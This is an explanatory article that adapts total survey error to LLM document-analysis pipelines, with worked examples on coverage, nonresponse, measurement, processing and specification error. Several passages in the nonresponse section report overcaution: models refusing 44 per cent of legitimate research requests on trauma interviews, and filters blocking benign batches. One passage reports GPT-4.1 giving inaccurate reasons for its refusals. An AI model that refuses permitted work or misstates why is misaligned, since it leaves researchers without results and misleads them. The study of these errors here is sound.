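# Total error in multi-stage LLM analysis pipelines

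## How surveys account for error, and what an LLM analysis pipeline does

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process a document and answer questions about it. Organisations now use them to analyse whole collections of documents, such as the replies to a public consultation or the published papers on a disease. An LLM analysis pipeline does this in a chain of automated steps, each using the output of the one before. The last step produces a figure, such as the share of respondents who raised a certain complaint. Mistakes can enter at any step. Survey statisticians have long studied how far such a final figure lies from the truth, and they call the whole gap total survey error.

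### The steps of a pipeline

Between July and October 2025, the European Commission received 4,325 responses to its consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer-protection law. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline they built to identify the topics those responses raised. The pipeline has the steps that most such systems share.

The first step is to collect the documents. Three entries were empty or unavailable, which left 4,322. Most were short texts typed into a web form. Another 338 came with PDF attachments, and after the researchers removed stray academic papers and annexes by hand, 259 documents remained.

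Optical character recognition software then converted the PDFs to plain text. A cleaning program deleted any line that appeared on more than 60 per cent of a document's pages, on the assumption that it was a header or footer. The program also deleted pages with fewer than 30 words and pages so repetitive that the recognition had probably failed.

The program then selected text to send to the model. It scored each paragraph from a PDF on its length and its mix of letters and digits, and generally passed on only those that scored at least 0.50. It passed on web-form texts without scoring them.

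The model then extracts information from the text or labels it. Bertaglia and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and sent it one passage at a time with a prompt that listed seven expected topics. They instructed it to name only topics that the passage explicitly supported, to copy at least one supporting quotation for each, and to return nothing for signatures, job titles and similar text. It returned nothing for 33.6 per cent of the passages.

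The pipeline must then group the extracted items. Of these, 88.6 per cent fell under the seven expected topics. For the rest, the model generated 1,458 different labels of its own, many of them near-duplicates. After a further step merged these, the project's public dashboard listed 224 additional topics. The last step is counting and summarising. The run produced 15,368 topic annotations with 20,951 quotations, and the dashboard shows how many submissions raised each topic, broken down by country or type of respondent.

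Bertaglia and colleagues also compared every quotation with its source paragraph and found an exact or close match for 99.1 per cent. This check rules out most invented quotations, but it cannot show whether the topic attached to a genuine quotation is correct, or how often the model missed a topic that a submission raised.

Other pipelines are simpler. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), the researchers sent each of 536 papers to a model in a single call, using the same prompt, and got back one structured record per paper. If a record had broken formatting, the pipeline applied a set of repair rules, and if those failed, a smaller model corrected only the formatting. All 536 papers ended up with a valid record, meaning one that a computer could parse. The researchers warn that the service's built-in PDF reader may lose tables,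 footnotes and appendices before the model processes anything.

### Why people do not check each output

The most obvious reason is volume. At one minute each, checking 15,368 annotations would take about 256 hours, more than six working weeks, and would still not find topics that the model missed. Bertaglia and colleagues cite a much larger earlier project that dealt with nearly three million comments on US federal regulations, which would take nearly 50,000 hours at the same pace.

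An organisation usually turns to a model because it has too much text to pay people to read it all, and a full manual check would bring back that expense. Privacy can also limit checking, even when the organisation could afford it. With medical notes or private conversations, the analyst may be allowed to see totals but not individual records.

So an overseer often has a total, and perhaps a small sample of checked items, and has to judge the total from that.

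### Where the idea of total survey error came from

Survey statisticians first studied the error that comes from observing only part of a population. In a 1934 paper, Jerzy Neyman showed that if researchers select people at random with known probabilities, their estimates are unbiased and they can calculate how far off those estimates are likely to be by chance. Groves (2011), in *Three Eras of Survey Research*, recalls the excitement this caused among young statisticians in Iowa and Washington, who invited Neyman to visit and taught one another what the paper implied.

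Neyman's theory needed every error other than sampling error to be very small, as Lyberg (2019) notes in a primer on the field. People questioned that assumption early on, but the profession was still busy promoting random sampling. By 1951 the US Census Bureau was treating the other errors as a subject in their own right. Its working paper *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys* (1951) defined the task as measuring a figure's total error, both sampling and non-sampling, and noted that non-sampling errors occur even when a survey covers the entire population.

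Likewise, a pipeline that processes every document in a collection has no sampling error with respect to that collection, so any error in its totals is non-sampling error.

Total survey error is the difference between a survey estimate and the true value. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a guide for US government agencies, divides its sources into five:

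- sampling error, from observing only some members of the population;
- coverage error, from members who are missing from the list that the survey works from, or who appear on it twice;
- nonresponse error, from people who do not answer, or who skip a question;
- measurement error, from answers that differ from the truth;
- processing error, from data entry, coding, editing and filling in missing values.

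Writers disagree about whether to include a sixth, specification error, which arises when the survey question differs slightly from the question the researcher wants answered. *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) includes it, but a chapter of the same book, *Total Survey Error Assessment for Sociodemographic Subgroups* (Wolter, Pineau and colleagues, 2017), leaves out mistakes in deciding what to measure. The wider definition seems better for LLM pipelines, because a prompt can easily ask for something slightly different from what the analyst means to count. Each of the non-sampling errors has a counterpart somewhere in a pipeline.

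### Accuracy measures from a single table

Most studies of LLM labelling report how often the model labels individual items correctly. The usual measures can all be calculated from one table. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 submissions truly raise a certain complaint, a prevalence of 20 per cent, and that a model labels all 1,000 with the following invented results.

| | Raises the complaint | Does not raise it | Total |
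|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Model does not flag it | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, also called recall | Share of true cases that the model flags | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 720 / 800 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are true cases | 160 / 240 = 0.67 |
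| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 320 / (320 + 80 + 40) = 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The model and the truth agree on 160 + 720 = 880 items, or 0.88 of the total. If the model flagged 24 per cent of items at random, it would still agree with the truth on a "yes" for 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 of items and on a "no" for 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608, a total of 0.656. Kappa is the agreement above this level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it.

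Precision, F1 and kappa all depend on prevalence. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to a collection where only 5 per cent of submissions raise the complaint, precision falls to 0.30, F1 to 0.43 and kappa to 0.39, while plain agreement rises slightly, to 0.895. An F1 score from one collection is therefore a poor guide to another where the thing of interest is rarer.

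None of these measures gives the error in the total, either. The model missed 40 true cases and wrongly flagged 80 others, so these mistakes partly cancel and the count is 40 too high, giving 24 per cent instead of 20. If it had wrongly flagged only 40, the count would have been correct even though 80 submissions were mislabelled. In practice, nobody has the true column, so researchers use reference labels, usually made by people, which also contain mistakes.

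### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *The total survey error framework*, explains bias and variance with a thought experiment in which a researcher runs the same survey 1,000 times and gets a range of estimates. Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

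To combine the two, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. Write *m* for the average estimate over all repetitions. Then

estimate − truth = (estimate − *m*) + (*m* − truth).

Square both sides and average over the repetitions. The first bracket gives the variance and the second the squared bias. The cross term vanishes, because the estimates lie above and below their own average by equal amounts. Hence

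mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The model from the table has a bias of 4 percentage points. Suppose an analyst runs it on a random sample from a very large collection and reports the flagged share with a 95 per cent confidence interval. Such an interval is a range calculated by a rule that, if its assumptions hold, takes in the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. The interval hit rate is how often it really does so. (Statisticians call this "coverage", which invites confusion with coverage error.)

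| Documents in the sample | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Interval hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.9 | about 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 | about 14% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | practically 0% |

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but the bias does not change. Adding documents therefore moves the estimate towards 24 per cent, which is wrong, and narrows the interval until it almost never includes the correct figure. This is why Biemer and colleagues warn that margins of error are too small when they leave out major sources of error.

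Reading fewer documents more carefully can also reduce the total error. If careful readers made no mistakes, a random sample of 100 documents would give them a standard error of exactly 4 points, which is as good as the model's count of the entire collection. A sample of 400 would halve that error. The Census Bureau's 1951 paper made the same point about surveys, that a small one with well-trained staff and thorough follow-up can be more accurate than a large one. But if a very small budget allowed only 50 documents, the readers' error would be about 5.7 points, and the biased model would be more accurate. For this reason, *Bit by Bit* warns against a single-minded preference for unbiased methods.

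A pipeline's output can vary between runs, which a fixed set of labels doesn't show. Bertaglia and colleagues ran their model at temperature 1.0, where it chooses each word partly by chance, so a second run over the same submissions could yield somewhat different topics. Repeating the run would show this variation but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Measuring the components against records

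Bias is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the true value. Groves and Lyberg observe in their review *Total survey error* (2010) that the designs needed to estimate the separate components of error are burdensome and that most surveys don't use them.

The simplest alternative is to compare a total with an independent source. In the 1980s, the US Energy Information Administration compared its fuel statistics with administrative records from the Department of Transportation. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reports that the two had always differed by 4 per cent. When the gap grew to 7 per cent, staff investigated and found that new types of company were producing gasoline by methods the survey did not cover. Comparing totals can reveal a problem, but someone still has to find the cause.

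Error models try to identify the causes of error. In 1961, Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad published a model that treated interviewers as a source of error alongside respondents. Its estimates showed that interviewers contributed so much error to the US census that the census switched to forms that people filled in themselves and posted back. Later models included more sources of error and were harder to use. Bailar and Biemer proposed a fuller model in 1984 but computed no estimates from it, because the errors interact and could not be separated using the data without an assumption that other research contradicted. Ten years later, Brick and colleagues had the same problem with a survey of college graduates. They had checked the answers of only 500 of 12,000 respondents, too few to correct the estimates without adding a lot of variance, so they advised users to use 99 per cent confidence intervals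 instead of 95 per cent ones for the figures most at risk of error.

Linking survey answers to records person by person avoids much of this problem. In *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination*, Meyer and Mittag (2021) linked three major household surveys to administrative records of payments in New York State from two large government transfer programmes. They split the total error into what they call generalized coverage error, item non-response error and measurement error.

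Linked records allow such a split. In a made-up example, a programme paid out $100 million, but a survey puts the total at $78 million. The researcher first adds up the recorded amounts for the households in the survey and scales the result up to the population. If that gives $96 million, then $4 million is missing because of who was in the survey and how it weighted them. Next, for households that skipped the question, the researcher replaces the recorded amount with the amount the survey office filled in. The total drops to $94 million, so item non-response accounts for another $2 million. The remaining $16 million is the difference between what households reported and what they received. The three parts add up to the full $22 million by construction, so the researcher doesn't need to model how the errors interact.

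Meyer and Mittag found that total survey error was large and that its size and composition varied. Measurement error was by far the largest component throughout. A bigger sample would not have reduced it, and a better response rate on the payment questions would not have removed most of the gap.

Their approach sets a demanding standard for work on LLM pipelines because it needs a true value for each item as well as a true total. It also depends on the quality of the records. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology cautions that agencies often do not edit or assess administrative data, and that a programme may define a family differently from a survey, in which case part of the gap comes from the definitions rather than from error. The difficulty is greater with reference labels for documents. A payment leaves a record that can be checked, but whether a letter to the Commission "raises"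 a topic is partly a matter of judgement, and two careful readers may disagree.

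## Where each kind of survey error arises in a pipeline

### Earlier adaptations of the framework

Several groups have adapted total survey error to data that do not come from questionnaires. Japec and colleagues (2015) and Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020) extended it to big data. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, extended it to digital traces, the posts, searches and clicks that people leave on online platforms. *TED-On* keeps the survey distinction between errors of representation, which concern who or what the data cover, and errors of measurement, which concern what the researcher learns from the data.

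One of their examples is a researcher who studies searches about the US president by collecting every query that contains the word "Trump". The collection includes queries about playing a trump card and omits those that say only "the president". The researcher can filter out the card-game queries later, but can recover the missing ones only by collecting the data again. Similarly, a later step in an LLM pipeline can discard an irrelevant document, but it cannot analyze a relevant one that an earlier step left out.

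A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) applied total survey error to AI itself in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). They sort uses of AI by role. AI can collect data as an interviewer or stand-in for respondents, analyse the answers, brief readers on the results, help draft questionnaires, or run several of these steps as one workflow. They conclude that the old concepts still apply but need adapting because models are opaque and can answer the same prompt differently each time, and because providers update them unpredictably.

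The task force treats mistakes in AI labelling as processing error because, in a survey, the respondent answers before anyone codes the reply. A document pipeline has no answer until the model produces a label, so a wrong label is better classed as measurement error. The total evaluation error framework in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is narrower, covering only the reliability of LLM scoring, not correctness or coverage.

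### Coverage error

The text that reaches the model is a pipeline's equivalent of a survey's contact list. A file may fail to download, or a search may miss it. A length limit may cut off the end of a document, as happened with a contract-review tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A submission may be counted twice if it arrives by both web form and email.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a system can lose before it reads the right text. The researchers gathered 800 PDF documents, some of them over 800 pages long, and hired people to write questions about them. Seventeen agents, which are models that choose their own next step, then answered 500 test questions. They could search the collection by keyword and view the matching pages. Of 8,499 answers, 3,273 were wrong. The researchers used the pages each agent cited to find the step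 where each error arose.

| Outcome | Answers | Share of all answers | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 412 | 4.8% | Nonresponse |
| Wrong document | 1,167 | 13.7% | Coverage |
| Right document, wrong page | 753 | 8.9% | Coverage |
| Right page, wrong answer | 941 | 11.1% | Measurement |
| Correct | 5,226 | 61.5% | None |

If every correct answer came from the right page, 14 per cent of the agents' answers were wrong because the agents missed the document, 11 per cent of the rest because they missed the page, and 15 per cent of those still remaining because they misread the page. Coverage error accounts for 59 per cent of the wrong answers.

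The mix of errors varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the right document for 21.4 per cent of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed it for only 4.0 per cent but misread the right page for 8.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 Nano gave no answer to 48.2 per cent. These models date from 2025, and the stronger ones had a smaller share of their errors in searching and a larger share in reading, so current models probably have fewer coverage errors than the table suggests. A pipeline that sends every document to the model has no search step, so it avoids search errors.

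The steps also affect each other. Having to search apparently made people read less accurately. They misread the right page for 9.4 per cent of questions when they did the same task with the same search tool, but answered 99.4 per cent correctly when given the right pages.

Literature reviews depend heavily on search. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of LLM agents that takes a review from research question to draft manuscript. In a trial run on chatbots and student learning, the collection at first held only one study from before 2023. After a check on the collection led to improvements, it held 19 such studies. The paper also cites results for TrialMind, a medical review system whose searches found 71 to 83 per cent of the relevant studies in a test based on 100 published reviews. TrialMind's searches did far better than the human-written ones used for comparison,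 which found 14 to 23 per cent, but they still missed at least one relevant study in six.

Checking the model's outputs cannot reveal a missing document, because a missing document has no output. An overseer needs an independent record for comparison, such as the consultation office's count of submissions. Comparing the length of each file with the length of the text sent to the model would reveal truncation. A tally by year, language or type of sender can also show an implausible gap, like the near-absence of older studies in the chatbot review.

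### Nonresponse error

*The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* distinguishes people who never answer (unit nonresponse) from those who skip a question (item nonresponse). A pipeline can have both kinds. A provider's safety filter may block a whole document, or the model may fill in nine fields of a record and leave the tenth blank. Timeouts and unparseable replies also cause nonresponse.

An empty result is ambiguous. In the Digital Fairness Act pipeline, it was the correct output for a signature or a job title. If a program also stores a refusal as an empty result or as "not found", nobody can later tell whether the topic was absent or the model did not answer.

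Failures do little harm to a percentage if they occur at random. The trouble starts when the failed items differ from the rest. Write *m* for the share of items that fail, *a* for the prevalence among answered items and *f* for the prevalence among failed ones. The true prevalence is (1 − *m*)*a* + *mf*. An analyst who reports *a* is therefore wrong by

*a* − [(1 − *m*)*a* + *mf*] = *m*(*a* − *f*).

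Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts show graphic violence, and a filter blocks 100 posts, 65 of them violent. That leaves 135 violent posts among 900, or 15 per cent instead of the true 20. The formula gives the same gap: 0.10 × (0.15 − 0.65) = −0.05. Counting the blocked posts as non-violent lowers the estimate further, to 13.5 per cent.

Surveys have nonignorable nonresponse when people's willingness to answer depends on what they would say. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) models this link for a question on life satisfaction, and its corrected estimates put many more people in the dissatisfied categories. With LLMs, the link between content and missing responses is partly deliberate, since safety filters are meant to block certain content.

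*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) shows why a low overall failure rate can mislead. Google's Gemini blocked about 1.1 per cent of the inputs instead of scoring them. The rate was about 4.8 per cent for material found with search terms about nudity, and close to zero for gambling or dangerous challenges. This breakdown rests on only 23 blocked items, because the other 41 in that part of the audit could not be tied to a category. Even so, a 4.8 per cent rate could nearly halve the measured prevalence of nudity. If 10 per cent of the material under those search terms truly showed nudity, and all the blocks fell on it, the measured prevalence would be about 5.5 per cent.

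Refusals can be far more common. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence. On average, the models refused 44 per cent of requests. The refusals often cited descriptions of injuries, slurs, or talk of race and sexual activity, although sexual risk and past trauma were among the subjects of the study. The refusal rate had almost no correlation with the researchers' measures of output quality, so those measures could not be used to tell how much was missing.

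Other studies found the same tendency with different material:

- In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), models had to rewrite hateful text in a non-toxic way, and the texts they wrongly refused were mostly more toxic than average.
- In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), filters removed explicit and gory images from a study of the emotions that pictures evoke. The researchers compared all the models again on the remaining images, which made the comparison fair but could not show how the blocked models would have rated the most extreme pictures.
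- In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing valid for 14 of 600 texts about mental-health crises. The researchers gave its results both without those texts and with them counted as errors.

Newer models can still fail to return answers. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Kimi K3 lost 157 of its 600 attempts to failed connections.

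Ordinary text can trigger a filter too, and when documents are sent in batches, one flagged document can block the rest of its batch. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), the Chinese provider Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 Wikipedia abstracts, although smaller prompts passed. Its error message did not identify the offending passage. With another provider, Moonshot, the researchers found the triggers by repeatedly splitting the batch, which took 105 requests.

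Detecting refusals is a source of error. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that ask a chatbot about different groups of people and score its replies for bias, often after discarding refusals. Of the three models tested, only Llama 3.1 refused. In one set of prompts, about what someone should do in settings such as housing and work, it refused 58 of 60 that mentioned North Koreans and 33 of 60 that mentioned Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". The first version of their search recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals with curly ones, all about North Koreans, and gave a ratio of 1.15.

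Kashif and colleagues call the loss a coverage limit, but in survey terms it is nonresponse, because the prompts did enter the pipeline. Their remedy is to report the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias scores. Counting failures by source, topic and length, and reading some of the documents that failed, would serve the same purpose in a document pipeline.

The model's own explanation for a refusal is less reliable evidence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat texts on social issues. In one run, GPT-4.1 attributed 103 of its 166 refusals to length, although the requests were within the provider's documented limits. When the researchers shortened the texts, the model accepted some of these requests but refused others again.

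### Measurement error

Survey respondents forget, misunderstand or distort their answers. In a pipeline, the equivalent error is a wrong label for a text that the model did receive.

Even a very accurate pipeline has some of this error. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a model to decide whether the verb "consider" expressed an evaluation in each of 1,454 lines of English. The model wrongly included 11 lines and wrongly left out 3, so it counted 648 cases instead of 640. The error rate ranged from zero for television and film dialogue to 1.52 per cent for academic writing. Differences this small hardly matter, but a less accurate model could produce larger ones that are mistaken for real differences between types of text.

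*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random error mainly weakens associations between variables, while systematic error distorts averages. For yes-or-no labels, random error can distort the average too. Suppose 5 per cent of documents have some property, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of mislabelling each document, whatever its content. The model will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent of them, nearly three times the true share, because there are many more non-cases to flag by mistake than cases to miss.

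Some errors come from the task, because its categories are ambiguous and even a careful human reader would have trouble applying them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates these from errors that come from the model. Its comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 supports the expectation that a more advanced model reduces model errors more than task errors. Upgrading the model may therefore do little to reduce errors caused by a badly defined category.

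To find measurement error, people have to label some of the documents that the LLM labeled, ideally a random sample. The comparison should cover totals as well as individual labels. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used LLMs to track attitudes to homelessness, reports the difference in prevalence between the models' labels and people's labels. The project's partners in city government wanted to know whether the models exaggerated how common hostile attitudes were, which can't be determined from an F1 score.

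### Processing error

Pipelines introduce processing error when they parse, merge, group and count model outputs.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5 how acceptable people in 90 societies would find everyday behaviour such as arguing at a party, and compared its estimates with a survey. They made 67,340 requests, but a parsing fault left them with ratings for only 15.6 per cent of them. From these ratings they calculated an average correlation of 0.209 between the model's estimates and the survey across societies, compared with 0.27 from the complete data.

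Every stored rating matched the model's original reply, so spot-checking the stored ratings would have found nothing wrong. Counting the empty cells would have revealed the fault. The researchers could repair the data without rerunning the model because they had saved every raw reply.

Grouping can lose information in a less visible way. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, human readers identified 11 main themes. The best run of the larger Llama model produced 6,968 different labels, including at least one match for each human theme. After clustering reduced these to 45, only 36 per cent of the human themes still had a match. The theme "masculinity", for example, ended up in a cluster named "Racial profiling and police bias". Part of the drop may be an artefact, because a program judged the matches by similarity of meaning, and with thousands of labels some could have matched by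 chance. Still, someone who saw only the final list could not have known that the model had originally picked up the missing themes.

A processing fault can even make a method look better than it is. One of the tools that Kashif and colleagues tested was HurtLex, a list of offensive words that includes "can". The software split "I can't" into "can" and "t", so it flagged every refusal, whichever group the prompt was about. As a result, HurtLex appeared to detect that the chatbot treated North Koreans worse when the researchers included refusals.

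Numbers can also change between steps, as Cruz and colleagues found when counts changed from one agent to the next. An overseer would catch this by checking at each step that the number of items going in equals the number coming out plus the number dropped for a recorded reason. To check the grouping, the overseer can trace a few final categories back to their source passages, and a few original labels forward to the categories that absorbed them.

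### Specification error

Some researchers use positive tweets about a president to measure approval. Sen and colleagues point out that these tweets may be about the president's private life rather than performance in office.

In a pipeline, the prompt can cause the same mismatch. Qualitative researchers call their labels "codes", and Zhu and colleagues at first asked the models for the codes in an interview. The replies were often about coded language, meaning slang, so the team switched to the word "themes". They could easily see that misunderstanding because the output was odd. The mismatch would be harder to notice if a prompt asked whether a submission mentions a topic when the analyst wants to know whether it complains about the topic, because the output would look sensible.

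A model can also answer a different question from the one asked. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes declined to make an estimate for the named society but offered a general number instead. A program that extracted the first number would have recorded it as an answer about that society. The researchers excluded all such replies, which were few because GPT-5 refused only 195 of 82,935 requests.

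The original prompt asked GPT-5 about people in general, whereas most of the survey's participants were students. Asking about students instead changed GPT-5's estimates noticeably but raised their correlation with students' real answers only from 0.28 to 0.30, so this mismatch explained little of the error.

Comparing the model's labels with those of human annotators who followed the same instructions won't reveal specification error, because the model and the annotators will have answered the same wrong question. A better test is to give the person who will use the figure some documents, without the prompt, and ask which ones should count.

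### Where the analogy strains

In a survey, interviewers, respondents and coders are different people. Statisticians can estimate how much error interviewers contribute, for example, by comparing results between interviewers with similar respondents. A pipeline often gives all these jobs to one model. Zhu and colleagues used the same Llama model to extract the labels and to name the clusters. With only one "interviewer", there is no variation between interviewers to measure, and any influence the model has biases every result. Rothschild and colleagues warn that risks rise substantially when AI takes on several overlapping roles, although they consider such systems extremely rare in survey work so far.

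Different respondents also make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a model that misunderstands a category may do so in every document. A second model is a limited check because it may make the same mistakes. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Gemini 3 Pro and the human participants were both 82.2 per cent accurate but often succeeded on different questions (kappa 0.24). Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43, so they shared more of their failures.

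Researchers can rerun a model on the same question, an advantage over surveys, where people remember being asked before. Repeated runs can still agree on a wrong answer. Eriksson and colleagues asked each model every question five times. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, but they correlated with the survey at only 0.23 across societies. Correcting for random noise raised the correlation to only 0.26.

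A rerun may not use quite the same instrument, either, because providers update models and filters can be inconsistent. Moonshot's filter blocked seven of eight runs with 1,024 Wikipedia abstracts. It is therefore worth saving outputs with the model version and date, even when a new run would be cheap.

### A checklist for each type of error

| Type of error | In a survey | In a pipeline | Measured example | What would reveal it |
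|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People are missing from the contact list or appear twice | Missing files, failed searches, truncated or duplicate documents | Agents missed the right document or page in 22.6% of answers (*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*) | An independent list of documents; text length before and after conversion; tallies by date and source; a search for duplicates |
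| Nonresponse | People do not reply or skip a question | Refusals, blocks, timeouts, blank fields, unreadable replies, "not found" | Small models refused 44% of requests about violence survivors' interviews (Zhu and colleagues) | A separate code for each kind of failure; failure rates by topic, group and length; reading some failed documents |
| Measurement | Answers differ from the truth | Wrong labels or values | 11 false positives and 3 false negatives raised a count from 640 to 648 (*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*) | People label a random sample; compare totals as well as individual labels |
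| Processing | Mistakes in data entry, coding or editing | Faults in parsing, merging, grouping, counting or summarising | A parser stored only 15.6% of ratings (Eriksson and colleagues) | Item counts that balance at every step; saved raw replies; tracing final categories back to the text |
| Specification | The question differs from what the researcher wants to know | The prompt, or the model's reading of it, differs from the analyst's question | Models asked for "codes" discussed slang (Zhu and colleagues) | The user of the figure judges some documents without seeing the prompt; reworded prompts |

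## Theory: how errors combine from stage to stage

A published total contains coverage, nonresponse, measurement and processing error. Some of these errors remove true cases from the count and others add false ones, so the error of the total depends on both the size of each error and how they combine.

### Losses in series

A true case enters the count correctly only if it gets through every stage. The collection must include the document, the model must return an answer, and the answer must be right. Write *r*₁ for the share of true cases that get through the first stage, *r*₂ for the share of the remaining cases that get through the second, and so on. After *k* stages,

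recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ.

If each stage keeps 90 per cent of the cases that reach it, 73 per cent remain after three stages and 53 per cent after six. The share remaining is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If a search finds 60 per cent of the relevant documents, the pipeline's recall is at most 60 per cent, however well the model reads them.

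The formula is exact as long as each factor is a share of the cases that reached that stage. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to chains of reasoning steps and points out that the steps need not be independent. But an analyst who multiplies recalls from separate tests of each stage is assuming independence.

### False alarms and the Rogan-Gladen correction

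A model also flags documents that are not cases. Let *p* be the prevalence among the documents it labels. It flags a share of the cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the non-cases equal to 1 − specificity. The share it flags overall, the apparent prevalence, is

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Gathering the terms in *p* gives

apparent prevalence = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*,

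and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it for screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judge models.

Setting the apparent prevalence equal to *p* shows where missed cases and false alarms balance, at

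*p* = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)].

A model with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 gives the right total only when 23 per cent of documents are cases. It overstates the total when cases are rarer than that and understates it when they are more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the overstatement can be severe when cases are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules, a model with sensitivity 0.90 that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless items will overstate the prevalence by about 90 per cent.

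### A worked example

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 documents are true cases. The collection misses 4 per cent of the documents, which contain 10 per cent of the true cases. The model returns nothing for a random 2 per cent of the collected documents and labels the remainder with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97.

| | Documents | True cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the question is about | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.00% are cases |
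| In the collection | 96,000 | 4,500 | 4.69% are cases |
| Answered by the model | 94,080 | 4,410 | 4.69% are cases |
| Flagged by the model | 6,659 | 3,969 | 7.08% of answered documents |

The recall is the series product, 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.794, so the pipeline finds 3,969 of the 5,000 cases. It also flags 2,690 documents that are not cases, which brings the reported total to 6,659. An analyst who treats the 94,080 answers as a random sample would report 7.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent, although the true figure is 5 per cent.

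The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.0708 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 4.7 per cent, which is the correct prevalence for the documents in the collection. The remaining gap of 0.3 percentage points is coverage error, which a correction for labelling mistakes cannot remove.

The result of repairing one stage at a time is less intuitive.

| What changes | Reported share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08% |
| The model never fails to answer | 7.08% |
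| The collection is complete | 7.35% |
| Sensitivity rises to 1 | 7.55% |
| Specificity rises to 1 | 4.22% |
| Specificity rises to 0.992 | 4.98% |

Completing the collection or perfecting the sensitivity makes the figure less accurate, because the missed cases had been offsetting some of the false alarms. Perfect specificity removes the false alarms but not the missed cases, so the figure falls below the truth. With a specificity of 0.992, the total is almost exactly right, although the pipeline still misses more than 1,000 cases. An overseer who compared this total with an independent source would find nothing wrong, but the agreement would disappear as soon as the prevalence changed or someone improved the search.

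### Where the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For a model with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.50, that is 0.10, so a one-point error in the apparent prevalence becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the divisor is this small. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the result is negative whenever the apparent prevalence is below the false positive rate.

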